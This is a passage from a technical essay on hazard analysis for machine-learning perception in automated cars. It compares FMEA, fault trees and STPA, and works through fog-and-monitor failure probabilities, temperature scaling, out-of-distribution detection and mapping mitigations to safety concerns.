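Burton acknowledges that engineers still have to establish the links in his model, through judgement and by investigating correlations. Until they do, readers may mistake a guess in one of its rows for a finding. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), for instance, reports that two detectors rarely predict small pedestrians in KITTI and attributes this to the scarcity of small objects in their training data. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the detectors with more small objects and changing nothing else.

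Correlations alone can mislead. Gansch and colleagues construct a case in which a camera-based detector works in sun, rain or snow and at low, medium or high brightness. Their probabilities give the following rates of missed objects:

| Brightness | Images that happen to have this brightness | All images, if engineers set this brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

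In the middle column, bright images look better. But 82.5% of the bright images are sunny, compared with 60% of all images, and the detector does well in sunshine. The right-hand column keeps the weather as it is. For high brightness the calculation is

P(miss | do(high)) = 0.6 · 0.040 + 0.3 · 0.080 + 0.1 · 0.105 = 0.0585

where 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the shares of sun, rain and snow, and "do" means that somebody sets the brightness instead of observing it. An engineer who trusted the correlation and brightened the images would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Moving towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. The differences are small and the data invented, but the example is enough to show that a well-meant measure can make a detector worse.

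To do this calculation, a team has to know which arrows to draw in the causal graph. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that the graph of a real system is often unknown and that researchers have to infer it from recorded data. It measures the strength of a link as the average causal effect, E[Y | do(V = 1)] − E[Y | do(V = 0)]. For example, V might be whether there is a vehicle on the left, and Y whether a collision occurs.

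Some links do have such measurements. Czarnecki and Kuwajima measured the step from error to collision by deleting detections in the simulator. In 2026, Bader and colleagues measured the step from a changed input to worse detection by replaying identical traffic through different camera rigs. The step from training data to insufficiency has the least evidence. Each test requires a new training run, and probably several, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

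Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers need all these links. A detector may miss a car because of its surroundings or because of noise that nobody can describe, and it may be impossible to produce a second image that differs only in that respect. They would instead divide driving into classes by vehicle type, pose, road and weather, measure how often hazardous error patterns occur in each class, and weight the results by how common the class is. This could show that a car is safe enough without listing any causes.

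It is less helpful when the rate turns out to be too high. The team then has to decide whether to buy data, change the architecture or restrict the ODD, and the wrong choice may waste months. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that causal knowledge helps at this point, and they use lists of known triggers to choose their classes. A sensible compromise would be to add a column for whether each link is measured, inferred from correlations or assumed. For the link between an unbalanced training set and missed pedestrians, many teams would have to write "assumed" until they had retrained the network and checked.

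## What mixing does to hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers work out how a system could hurt someone, what would have to go wrong first, and how likely that is. They might copy entries straight from a list of safety concerns, since these look like things that can go wrong. The result depends on the method, because failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault trees and Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) all separate causes from consequences, but at different points and in different directions.

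### Three methods and the entries they accept

An FMEA starts with the parts of a system and works forward to the consequences. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), which applies the method to the cameras of automated cars, describes four stages. The team lists the ways each part can fail, called failure modes, and establishes the causes and effects of each. It then ranks the failure modes by a combination of probability and severity, and acts on the worst.

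Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, analyse two amplifiers that do the same job in parallel. Each has a 0.001 probability of failing. Nine in ten failures leave an open circuit, which is harmless because the other amplifier keeps working. One in twenty is a short circuit, which brings down the system, and they cautiously assume that the remaining one in twenty does too. The probability of losing the system to a single amplifier fault is therefore 0.0002, instead of the 0.002 it would be if every failure brought down the system.

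The calculation works because "open" and "short" are ways of failing. So is "misses a pedestrian in fog", but "distributional shift" belongs in the column for causes. "Brittleness" covers failure modes with different effects, such as missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there, so a team that enters it as a single mode can't fill in the severity. Burton does propose an analysis similar to FMEA in which the failure modes are types of insufficiency. The team considers which types could lead the system to violate a safety goal, and what causes them.

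A fault tree works backwards from one undesired event, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian, to its immediate causes and then to theirs. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. Stamatelatos and colleagues insist on small steps because a large one skips the causes in between. The immediate cause of the car's failure to brake is that the brakes received no command or didn't obey one. An analyst who goes straight to "brittleness" leaves out worn brakes and faulty planning software.

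Fault tree analysis requires each box in the tree to state what the fault is and when it occurs. "The network outputs no bounding box for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in fog" meets this rule. "Brittleness" doesn't, because a brittle network is brittle all the time. If it were entered as an event, its probability would be 1, and under an OR gate it would make the accident certain on every drive.

In STPA, the analyst looks for causes only in the last of four steps, after identifying the hazards and the unsafe control actions. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the context, and the resulting hazards. A description for a car might include "the planner does not give the brake command while a pedestrian is in the car's path." The context has to be the actual state of the road, even if the planner's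 model of it is wrong. Causes, such as a detector missing the pedestrian, belong in the last step's causal scenarios, which the Handbook calls loss scenarios.

Four common entries would therefore go in these places:

| List entry | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift, such as unfamiliar fog | Cause of a failure mode | Condition that changes the probability of other events | Part of a loss scenario |
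| Brittleness | Several failure modes, one for each kind of wrong output | Probability of a wrong output under a stated condition | Reason for false feedback to the planner |
| Unreliable confidence | Failure mode of the component that reports or uses the confidence | Event that an AND gate joins to the wrong output | Missing or false feedback |
| Lack of interpretability | No row | No branch | No place in the car's own control loops |

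### Hazards and their causes

Khlaaf (2023) complains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

Schnitzer and colleagues call the 24 entries of their Siemens list "AI hazards". They cite ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide to safety in standards, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and ISO 26262, which narrows this to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. They consider neither definition directly suitable for AI, because what counts as working properly varies with the application. Software that screens job applicants, for instance, also has to treat men and women alike. They therefore define AI hazards as the underlying causes of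 a system's inability to do what people intend.

Read literally, the general guide allows bad labels to count as a hazard, since they can lead to injury and so are a potential source of harm. This becomes a problem when a car maker has to rate its hazards. Under ISO 21448, engineers evaluate severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur) and controllability (whether the people involved could avert it).

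Czarnecki and Kuwajima use hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which finds hazardous behaviour by applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to what the car should do. A car that doesn't brake for a stationary vehicle could hit it, and a car that brakes too hard could be hit from behind. "Lack of robustness" can lead to either hazard, because a disturbed image can hide a real obstacle or produce a false one, so analysts can't give it a single severity rating.

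According to the *STPA Handbook*, people often confuse hazards with their causes. Its examples of causes mistaken for hazards include "hydraulic leak", "operator is distracted" and "brake failure not annunciated". The last resembles a detection error that a confidence monitor fails to flag. By the Handbook's criteria, a hazard is a state of the whole system that designers want to prevent and that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. "The car is too close to a pedestrian for its speed" would qualify.

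None of the four entries in the table meets the Handbook's criteria for a hazard. Unfamiliar fog is a state of the environment, which the designers can't control. Brittleness and unreliable confidence are properties of components. Lack of interpretability is the normal condition of a deep neural network, and the criteria exclude "aircraft in flight" for a similar reason, since aircraft are supposed to fly.

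The rule is meant to keep the search for causes wide. If a team lists "the network misses a pedestrian" as the hazard, it may never look for the case in which the network detects the pedestrian but the planner brakes too late. The Handbook also recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards, so a list of 24 is probably at the wrong level of detail.

Schnitzer and colleagues openly define what they mean by "hazard", and a team can use the term consistently in its own documents. But a safety engineer may copy "lack of robustness" into the car's hazard table because the paper and the table both use the word "hazard".

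### A fault tree for fog

An invented example illustrates how much an entry's position can matter. A network has to detect pedestrians in a car's path, and each time it has to do so is a *demand*. A missed pedestrian has no confidence value, so a confidence monitor checks the network's scores across the whole image and slows the car if the output seems untrustworthy. Fog unlike any in the training data affects 2% of demands.

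| | Unfamiliar fog | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 2% | 98% |
| Network misses the pedestrian | 10% | 0.5% |
| Monitor fails to flag an error | 80% | 20% |
| Misses, as a share of all demands | 0.200% | 0.490% |
| Unflagged misses, as a share of all demands | 0.160% | 0.098% |

Within each column, the monitor's failures are independent of the network's, so the rates multiply. Adding the two columns gives totals of 0.69% for misses and 0.258% for unflagged misses, which are the dangerous ones.

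In the correct tree, an OR gate joins the two columns. Below it, one AND gate joins fog, a miss given fog, and a monitor failure given fog. A second AND gate joins the corresponding inputs for other conditions. Stamatelatos and colleagues build a tree for a rocket-fuel explosion the same way. Their AND gate joins a leak, the chance that a leak is large enough to explode, and the chance that a large leak meets an ignition source.

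Now suppose an analyst works from a mixed list, in which brittleness and unreliable confidence are two separate concerns of equal rank. The analyst enters the monitor's failure as an alternative cause of the accident, next to the miss. Across all conditions, the monitor would fail to flag an error on 0.02 · 0.8 + 0.98 · 0.2 = 21.2% of demands. If the analyst treats the two events as independent, an OR gate gives

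1 − (1 − 0.0069)(1 − 0.212) ≈ 0.217

This result, 21.7%, is 84 times too high. Even if the network missed nothing, the tree would still give 21.2%, although the monitor would have no errors left to flag.

A more careful analyst sees that the accident takes both a miss and a monitor failure, and uses an AND gate. But it is easy to then multiply the two totals:

0.0069 · 0.212 ≈ 0.00146

This is 0.146%, and the true figure is 1.8 times as high. The product is too low because fog makes both failures more likely on the same demands. Let f be the share of foggy demands, m₁ and m₀ the miss rates with and without fog, and s₁ and s₀ the monitor's failure rates with and without fog. Then

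P(both) = P(miss) · P(monitor fails) + f(1 − f)(m₁ − m₀)(s₁ − s₀)

The last term, which the product leaves out, is 0.02 · 0.98 · 0.095 · 0.6 ≈ 0.00112. When some demands are foggy and others aren't, this term is zero only if fog has no effect on the network or no effect on the monitor.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three redundant components that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion demands. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, they fail together once in 100,000 demands, which is 10,000 times as often.

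Multiplying the totals becomes more misleading the better the backup performs in ordinary weather. The error is smaller in the fog example because the monitor is mediocre even without fog. If the monitor failed to flag only 1% of errors in other conditions, the true rate of unflagged misses would be 0.165%, but the product of the totals would be 0.018%, about nine times too low.

The shortcut also changes what the team would repair first. The product of the totals implies that halving the misses in other conditions would reduce unflagged misses by 36%, and halving the misses in fog would reduce them by 14%. The correct figures are 19% for other conditions and 31% for fog, so the team should address the misses in fog first.

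An FMEA could miss the problem entirely because it covers single faults, not combinations. For a missed pedestrian, the team might write that the monitor slows the car down. For a monitor failure, the team might write that there is no effect while the network works, so both faults would look harmless.

Khlaaf considers both FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for machine learning. Engineers developed them for hardware parts that fail at random and at known rates, whereas software fails systematically because of its design. Leveson (2026) similarly argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the assumptions about accident causes behind fault trees and HAZOP are no longer complete.

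This objection applies to the fog example. The trained network may be deterministic, and the 10% is the share of foggy scenes on which it errs. That share can change with the region, the season or the next software update, while a valve's failure rate is usually more stable. The objection is a reason not to trust the percentages for long, but it doesn't affect the choice between an OR gate and an AND gate, which an analyst has to get right even without numbers.

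### One event under two names

Overlapping entries lead to double counting, as with the 100 missed pedestrians that a team filed under two concerns. An OR gate over "brittleness" (all misses, 0.69%) and "distributional shift" (misses in unfamiliar fog, 0.2%) gives 0.89%, which is too high because the 0.69% already includes the misses in fog.

With an AND gate, the same overlap makes the car look safer than it is. An analyst might reason that an accident requires both a shift and a brittle network, and enter the foggy misses once under each name. The tree then gives 0.002 · 0.002, or one in 250,000, for something that happens once in 500 demands. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe both errors, which occur because the calculation treats one failure with two names as two failures. They advise teams to agree on names before drawing the tree, because changing them afterwards is difficult and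 likely to introduce new mistakes.

They also warn against assembling a fault tree from the rows of an FMEA. Nobody selected the causes in an FMEA according to the logic of a particular accident, so one cause may repeat or contain another without anyone noticing. An analyst has to work out these relations to build a fault tree, but both an FMEA and a list of concerns leave them open.

### Entries that change the numbers

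Lack of interpretability has no branch in the fog tree. Because it is always present, adding it under an OR gate would make the accident certain, and adding it under an AND gate would leave the result unchanged. It affects how well anyone knows the other probabilities.

If engineers don't understand why the network misses pedestrians in fog, they can't easily tell whether the fog in their tests resembles the fog the car will meet. They might have to allow for a miss rate of 5% to 20% in fog, and for a monitor that fails to flag 60% to 95% of errors there. Even if the rates for other conditions are held fixed, the share of unflagged misses could range from 0.158% to 0.478%. If the limit is 0.3%, the team no longer knows whether the car meets it, even though the car hasn't changed. The rates for other conditions are uncertain for the same reason, so the full range is wider.

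Poor training labels have no branch either, but for another reason. The labelling took place before the first drive, so it isn't an event that may or may not happen on a given demand. Poor labels may be one reason the network misses 10% of pedestrians in fog instead of 5%. An analyst could try to extend the tree down to the labels, but Stamatelatos and colleagues advise against going deeper than the available data. Few teams could say how many of the misses in fog come from bad labels.

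A fault tree is therefore a poor place to record much of what the lists contain. Many of the causes in the 2024 Bosch list concern data and design choices made before the first drive. These causes help determine the tree's probabilities but do not appear in it. To learn how to lower the 10%, a team needs a separate causal analysis of the network, like the one Burton proposes.

### Lists as prompts

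A competent analyst can avoid these mistakes when using a mixed list. After reading "unreliable confidence", they will ask what in the car uses the confidence, find the monitor, and put it under an AND gate. They might have forgotten the monitor without that entry.

Safety engineers have long used lists in this way. In a preliminary hazard analysis, an early survey of a new design, they use checklists to help find dangerous elements. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a separate, later step in which the engineers work out which events could turn those elements into accidents. Schnitzer and colleagues modelled their framework partly on this kind of analysis.

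An analyst can also use a concern list to check a finished tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues reject building a tree from FMEA rows but recommend checking one against them, and an analyst can do the same with a concern list by asking where each entry appears in the tree or why it is absent. The obstacles to assessment are useful here for questioning the tree's estimates. The 10% may be too low because the test images resembled the training images, which is the concern listed as "leakage". The entry on rare cases gives the analyst a reason to ask how many pedestrians in fog the estimate is based on.

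It is less certain that analysts re-sort the entries reliably. The *STPA Handbook* describes the most common mistake in the last step of STPA as listing single factors, such as "loss of power", instead of writing a scenario that connects them. An analyst who does this can overlook how factors combine, which is the problem in the example of fog and the monitor.

STPA users once called these factors "hazard causal factors", but the Handbook replaced that term with "loss scenarios". In a Japanese article on this change, *STPA 分析での HCF（ハザード因果要因）から LS(損失シナリオ）への変遷の理由*, an engineer who chaired a committee on Leveson's methods recalls her saying in 2015 that the old term had been a mistake because it led people to treat the causes of accidents like a checklist. This is one person's memory of a conversation, but it suggests that people fall back on lists even when they use a method designed to reveal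 interactions.

Khlaaf criticizes collected lists of AI hazards more broadly, because they don't show how a harm applies to a particular system, how likely it is, or how to look for it. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a list that perfectly separates causes, symptoms and desired properties.

### Studies of systems with machine learning

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers, selected from 144 search results, that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. Qi and colleagues regard this as a gap because the root cause of a network's error can lie in its data, architecture or training, where an analysis of the finished car won't find it. None of the 31 papers analysed anything smaller than a whole component, such as the layers inside a network.

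They therefore propose an extension called DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for the stages of development and for the network's layers. Lack of interpretability, which has no place elsewhere, could fit here. If the developers are controllers who adjust the network and rely on test results as feedback, then an opaque network deprives them of feedback they need. The *STPA Handbook* already lists missing feedback as a cause of unsafe control actions.

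Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on an object detector for underwater vehicles and on an automatic emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. For the braking system, they mainly compared DeepSTPA's control structure with the one in an existing STPA analysis, reasoning that a model with more control actions can reveal more unsafe ones. DeepSTPA's control structure includes the developers, so it will almost inevitably contain more control actions, and the comparison is weak evidence that the method finds more real dangers. The study also doesn't test the effect of mixing, because it compares two versions of a method rather than two ways of sorting the same concerns.

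*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) mentions two more proposals. One uses STPA to derive safety requirements for perception components that use machine learning. The other combines STPA with CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents, to analyse deep neural networks in automated driving. Both are methods of analysis, but testing the effect of mixing would require comparing analysts.

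Such a comparison could be small because the fog example fits on one page, whereas a full STPA is labour-intensive and needs experts, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). Researchers could give two groups of safety engineers the same description of the car and the same rates, give one group a mixed list and the other a sorted list, and ask both for the probability of an unflagged miss. The answers would be easy to score, because 21.7% would suggest that an engineer had used the wrong gate, and 0.146% that they had forgotten a common cause.

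## What mixing does to the choice of mitigations

If a fault tree shows that most unflagged misses happen in fog, the team still has to decide whether to record more foggy images, improve the confidence monitor or keep the car off the road in fog. Concern lists are supposed to help with this choice by listing mitigations for each concern.

### Nine concerns and ten mitigations

Willers and colleagues published such a mapping in 2020. Arranged by mitigation, it looks like this:

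| Mitigation | Concerns it is listed against |
|---|---|
| Reliable confidence information | Data distribution; shift over time; rare critical situations; unreliable confidence; brittleness |
| Testing | Data distribution; rare critical situations; unreliable confidence; brittleness |
| Deep analysis of test results | Data distribution; rare critical situations; brittleness |
| Continuous learning and updating | Shift over time; rare critical situations; brittleness |
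| Well-justified data acquisition | Data distribution; rare critical situations |
| Gray-box methods, which partly explain a network's predictions | Incomprehensible behaviour; unreliable confidence |
| Labelling guidelines | Labelling quality; data distribution |
| Threat models and defences against attacks | Brittleness |
| Data partitioning guidelines | Separation of test and training data |
| Evaluating performance with respect to safety | Metrics that ignore safety |

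Three concerns (data distribution, rare critical situations and brittleness) have five mitigations each. Four have only one: incomprehensible behaviour, labelling quality, the separation of test and training data, and the metrics.

These counts are a poor guide to how well engineers can deal with a concern. Partitioning guidelines are the only mitigation for poor separation, but they help a lot if people follow them. For example, they keep consecutive frames of a video in the same part of the dataset and require test images from other days and places. Brittleness has five mitigations but is still hard to deal with. In 2020, Willers and colleagues knew of only two defences that worked to some degree against deliberate attacks and had some acceptance among researchers. Most other defences had looked good until someone found a way around them.

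The titles of two mitigations only restate the concern as a goal. For unreliable confidence, the mitigation is "enabling the output of reliable confidence information", and for metrics that ignore safety, it is to evaluate performance with respect to safety. The text under these titles does contain methods. For confidence, engineers can rescale the network's scores or run many random variations of the network. For metrics, they can count only the objects that matter to the car's braking, and treat a miss over several consecutive frames as worse than a miss in one. But the table lists only the titles, so a team that copies it into its safety plan leaves out the methods.

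The table also lists more concerns for some mitigations than the text does. The text recommends testing for three concerns, and the table adds a fourth, unreliable confidence. The table also adds the data distribution to the concerns addressed by analysing test results, and brittleness to those addressed by updating the network. The paper does not explain how updating makes a network less brittle.

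### Five jobs in one column

The mitigations in this mapping do five different jobs:

| Job | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a cause | The data or design, and so the next network trained with them | Recording more wheelchair users |
| Reducing a weakness | The network, whatever the origin of the weakness | Adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images |
| Catching an error in use | What the car does with a wrong output | Slowing down when confidence is low |
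| Measuring | What the team knows | Counting missed pedestrians in rain |
| Making evidence more trustworthy | How far the team can rely on what it knows | Keeping test images apart from training images |

Removing a cause has a longer-lasting benefit than reducing a weakness. Corrected labels help every later network trained on them, whereas developers have to repeat adversarial training for each new network.

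As in the earlier bound on the failure rate, if e is the share of images with a dangerous error and d the share of those errors that the car catches, the share that gets through is

e · (1 − d)

Removing a cause or reducing a weakness lowers e, and catching more errors in use raises d. Measuring gives the team an estimate of e or d, and better evidence makes the estimate more believable, but neither changes the rate of uncaught errors. If e is 2% and d is 50%, 1% of images lead to an uncaught error. The team can reduce this to 0.5% by halving e or by raising d to 75%, and can compare the cost of each.

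Testing therefore doesn't reduce risk until someone acts on the result. Suppose a team tests a detector on 1,000 pedestrians in heavy rain and finds that it misses 40. The test doesn't change that 4% miss rate. The risk falls only when the team adds rainy images to the training data, makes the car drive more slowly in rain, or takes heavy rain out of the ODD. Testing is still needed, because it shows the team that rain is a problem and a bad result can stop a release. But a team can complete two of the five mitigations for rare critical situations, testing and the analysis of test results, without changing anything in the car.

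The list that Schnitzer and colleagues applied to a driverless train in 2024 has a single column for "Metrics and Mitigation Measures". For the track detector's lack of robustness, the column contains an argument that attacks are irrelevant, a test on perturbed images and a search for unknown weaknesses. None of these makes the detector more robust. The accompanying process requires the team to correct the detector if a measurement misses its target, so the column is better understood as a list of evidence. However, a manager who sees the column filled in might not budget for repairs.

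Some measurements can help a team choose a repair. For wrong labels, Schnitzer and colleagues propose training the same model twice, once on accurate labels and once on deliberately corrupted ones, and comparing the results on a clean test set. If the difference is small, the money for relabelling is probably better spent elsewhere.

One mitigation can also do different jobs for different concerns. Labelling guidelines remove a cause when the concern is poor labelling. They help with measuring when the concern is a poor data distribution, because the team can count how often rain occurs if annotators record the weather in each image. The entry on attacks combines several jobs under one title. Engineers specify what an attacker could do, because a meaningful test requires it. They then train the network to resist such attacks, and they may add a second network that detects attacks during the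 drive.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common remedy for unreliable confidence, and it is easy to mistake for a remedy for wrong answers. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With temperature scaling, engineers first divide every score by the same number T, the temperature:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σₖ exp(z_k / T)

They choose the T that gives the best calibration on a set of held-out images. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence.

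Suppose an image gets a score of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "cyclist". With two classes, the confidence in "pedestrian" depends only on the difference between the scores:

- At T = 1, it is 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95.
- At T = 2, it is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·⁵) ≈ 0.82.

The network predicts "pedestrian" at both temperatures, because 4 is still more than 1 after both are divided by the same number. If the image shows a cyclist, both predictions are wrong.

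The lower confidence helps only if a later component uses it. For example, the planning software might slow down or give more weight to the radar whenever the confidence is below 0.9. It would then accept the network's answer at T = 1 and take one of these precautions at T = 2.

Even then, the planner can't use the temperature to identify which answers are wrong. Suppose that 100 images all have the scores 4 and 1, and that the network is right on 82 of them. A confidence of 0.82 is then well calibrated. With a threshold of 0.9, the planner defers on all 100, which catches the 18 errors but also causes 82 unnecessary deferrals. No choice of T can separate the 18 from the 82, because their scores are identical.

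With two classes, deferring when confidence is below 0.9 at T = 2 has the same effect as deferring below 0.988 at T = 1. Scaling makes confidence match how often answers are correct, so engineers can derive the threshold from how harmful a miss and a false alarm would be. With three or more classes, a new temperature can change which images get the highest confidence, but Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that this happens only for unusual combinations of scores. They tested three image classifiers and compared each with an ideal system that defers on wrong answers first. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap to the ideal largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed how answers were ranked by confidence.

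This creates a problem for a row in Burton's table that lists temperature scaling as a mitigation for incorrect classification but names no measure for use during operation, without which the classification stays incorrect. Burton probably has a rejection step in mind, since the row's metrics are the "remaining" error and accuracy rates, which scaling alone would not change. Elsewhere he lists evaluating a network's certainty during operation as a separate measure. Adding that measure, with a threshold and a response for the car, would complete the row.

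The software's response to a low-confidence box matters as much as the threshold. If it discards every box below 0.9 instead of deferring, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes it miss the pedestrian in the example, whom it would detect at temperature 1.

### The same measure against two concerns

Engineers usually fit the temperature on images like those in the training data, where the method works well. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that it cut one network's calibration error on a standard set of small photographs from 4.16% to 1.14%. A team could reasonably cite such a result as evidence that it has addressed unreliable confidence. The 2020 mapping also pairs reliable confidence with distributional shift, so the team might cite the same result as evidence that it has addressed that concern too.

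Experiments on shifted images are evidence against doing so. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under simulated cloud. In fairly heavy cloud, the calibration error was 0.403 with a temperature fitted on clear images and 0.400 without scaling. This isn't surprising, because a temperature fitted on clear images contains no information about cloud. Ensembles reduced the error somewhat, but it was still large.

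Results on ordinary photographs are more mixed. According to *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), temperature scaling often helps on corrupted photographs, but much less under severe corruption, especially noise. The paper's modified method did better on average at all five levels of severity. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration can even make confidence less reliable under severe shift.

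Teams sometimes have to choose which concern a measure should address. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared two ways of combining temperature scaling with an ensemble. Scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, while scaling the average tended to give better calibration on images similar to the training data.

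The conflict is sharper for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small image classifier, one normally and the other with "outlier exposure", in which it also saw unrelated images and learned to be uncertain about them. Outlier exposure made the network better at detecting most kinds of object it had no class for, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

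Both tests concern distributional shift. The network has no correct class for an entirely new kind of vehicle, so the best it can do is raise an alarm, but it should recognise a familiar bus in snow. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the field's usual convention that a detector of unfamiliar inputs should treat the bus in snow as familiar. In the formula, outlier exposure raises d for new kinds of object and e for known ones. A mapping that only pairs concerns with mitigations can record the benefit but not the harm. Abrecht and colleagues mention a similar side effect of adversarial training, which may lower accuracy on ordinary images or robustness to some other disturbances.

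Li and colleagues also tested how well a network's uncertainty reveals unfamiliar images. When the threshold let 95% of familiar images pass as familiar, it also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks. One reason is that uncertainty about the label is different from unfamiliarity. A network can be uncertain about a photograph containing several objects even if it resembles the training images, while a network trained on cars and lorries may confidently label a dog as a lorry.

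At these rates, a monitor would be hard to use. If 1% of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, the monitor catches fewer than 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 familiar ones. Fewer than 8% of its alarms are real, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would usually do so unnecessarily.

A monitor can also help with one concern and hurt another that looks almost the same. *TrustLoRA* (2025) cites earlier findings that popular detectors of unfamiliar inputs make it harder to spot wrong answers on familiar ones. Engineers who install such a detector to handle distribution shift should check that their confidence monitor still catches wrong answers on familiar inputs.

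### One monitor for five concerns

There is a good case for measures that serve several concerns. They save money, since a team can develop and maintain one monitor instead of five and spend more on improving it. A monitor may also catch errors whose cause nobody has thought of. Engineers can only record missing images if they know what is missing, but a car can slow down whenever confidence is low, whatever the reason. This advantage of catching errors over removing causes is greatest on open roads, where no list of causes is complete.

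The drawback of sharing a monitor is that all the concerns lose their protection at the same time. Suppose that a monitor fails completely on 10% of days. If five concerns share it, all five are unprotected on those days. If each concern has its own monitor with the same failure rate and the monitors fail independently, at least one concern is unprotected on 41% of days, but all five are unprotected on only 0.001% of days. The average is 0.5 unprotected concerns per day in both cases, but sharing concentrates them on fewer days. In practice, separate monitors wouldn't be fully independent, because fog can defeat several at once, so their advantage would be smaller.

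The 2020 mapping depends on confidence more than the number of mitigations suggests. If confidence turned out to be unreliable, data distribution, rare critical situations and brittleness would each still have four mitigations. But most of the other mitigations are applied before or between drives. Apart from detectors for deliberate attacks, reliable confidence is the only one of the ten meant mainly to catch errors while the car is moving. Willers and colleagues briefly mention other ways to do this, such as object tracking and plausibility checks, but don't list them as mitigations.

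They also write that it is an open question how to determine whether a confidence measure is reliable enough for automated driving. So engineers didn't know how to verify the mitigation with the most entries in the table. It would make sense to back it up with a check that doesn't use the network's scores, such as a comparison with radar.

### Who owns a measure

Abrecht and colleagues put "Uncertainty quantification challenges" under network characteristics, which suggests that it belongs to the machine learning engineers. But they can fit a temperature perfectly and still achieve nothing if the planner ignores confidence. Splitting the concern by job shows who else has to contribute:

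| Job | Measure against unreliable confidence | Natural owner |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a cause | Replace a loss that encourages overconfidence | Machine learning engineers |
| Reducing a weakness | Fit the temperature | Machine learning engineers |
| Catching an error in use | Defer below 0.9 and slow down | System engineers |
| Measuring | Check calibration at night and in rain | Test engineers |
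| Making evidence more trustworthy | Keep the images for fitting apart from the test images | Data engineers |

The owners also need to tell each other about changes. Suppose the machine learning engineers refit the temperature on new images and get 1.3 instead of 2. An image with scores of 4 and 1 now has a confidence of 0.91, so the car no longer defers on it, even though the system engineers haven't changed the threshold. The new temperature may be right, but it alters how the car drives, so the system engineers should know about it before release.

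Outlier exposure could create a conflict between engineers who own different concerns. An engineer responsible for unfamiliar objects would want to use it, but it would reduce accuracy for a colleague responsible for recognising pedestrians in snow. If each concern has an owner but the network as a whole has none, nobody has the authority to weigh one effect against the other.

With updating, responsibility extends beyond the development team. Willers and colleagues envisage that developers retrain the network in a data centre and send the new version to cars over the air or through workshops. Suppose the old network misses a new type of delivery van 10% of the time and the new network 1% of the time. If 80% of cars have the update, the rate across the fleet is

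0.8 · 1% + 0.2 · 10% = 2.8%

which is almost three times what the developers measured on the new network. Most of the remaining misses come from cars without the update, so at this point the company would gain more by getting the update into those cars than by improving the network again.

The table that Schnitzer and colleagues recommend could hold most of this. It has columns for the life-cycle stage and the system component, and a concern that affects several stages or components gets several rows. A team would only need to add the job and its owner to each row. For the delivery van, one row would then list retraining as a job for the machine learning engineers, and another would list installing the update as a job for the people who run the workshops.

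## What mixing does to the claim that every concern is covered

Once every row of such a table has an owner and the work is finished, a team may argue by enumeration that the network is acceptably safe, because the table lists all the concerns and the team has dealt with each one. This argument is attractive because an assessor can go down the list and ask for evidence that each concern was dealt with.

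### What the argument needs

The conclusion follows only if these claims hold:

- *Completeness*: every way in which the component could be unsafe falls under some entry.
- *Discharge*: the team has evidence for each entry that really settles it.
- *Combination*: the risks left over under the separate entries are acceptable when taken together.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) includes the completeness claim in its method for writing safety cases. Whenever a writer splits a claim into parts, a "sideclaim" has to establish that there are no other parts. In the paper's example, an electrician has installed a light and shows that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are in order. A reviewer objects that any of them might work now and fail soon. The electrician's checks are still correct, but the claim that the light is OK loses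 its support until someone answers the objection.

The claim becomes unsupported, but not necessarily false. The German train project could not show that it had mitigated four of its 22 concerns. This meant that the list could not yet support the claim that the project's obstacle detector was safe, but it did not show that the detector was unsafe.

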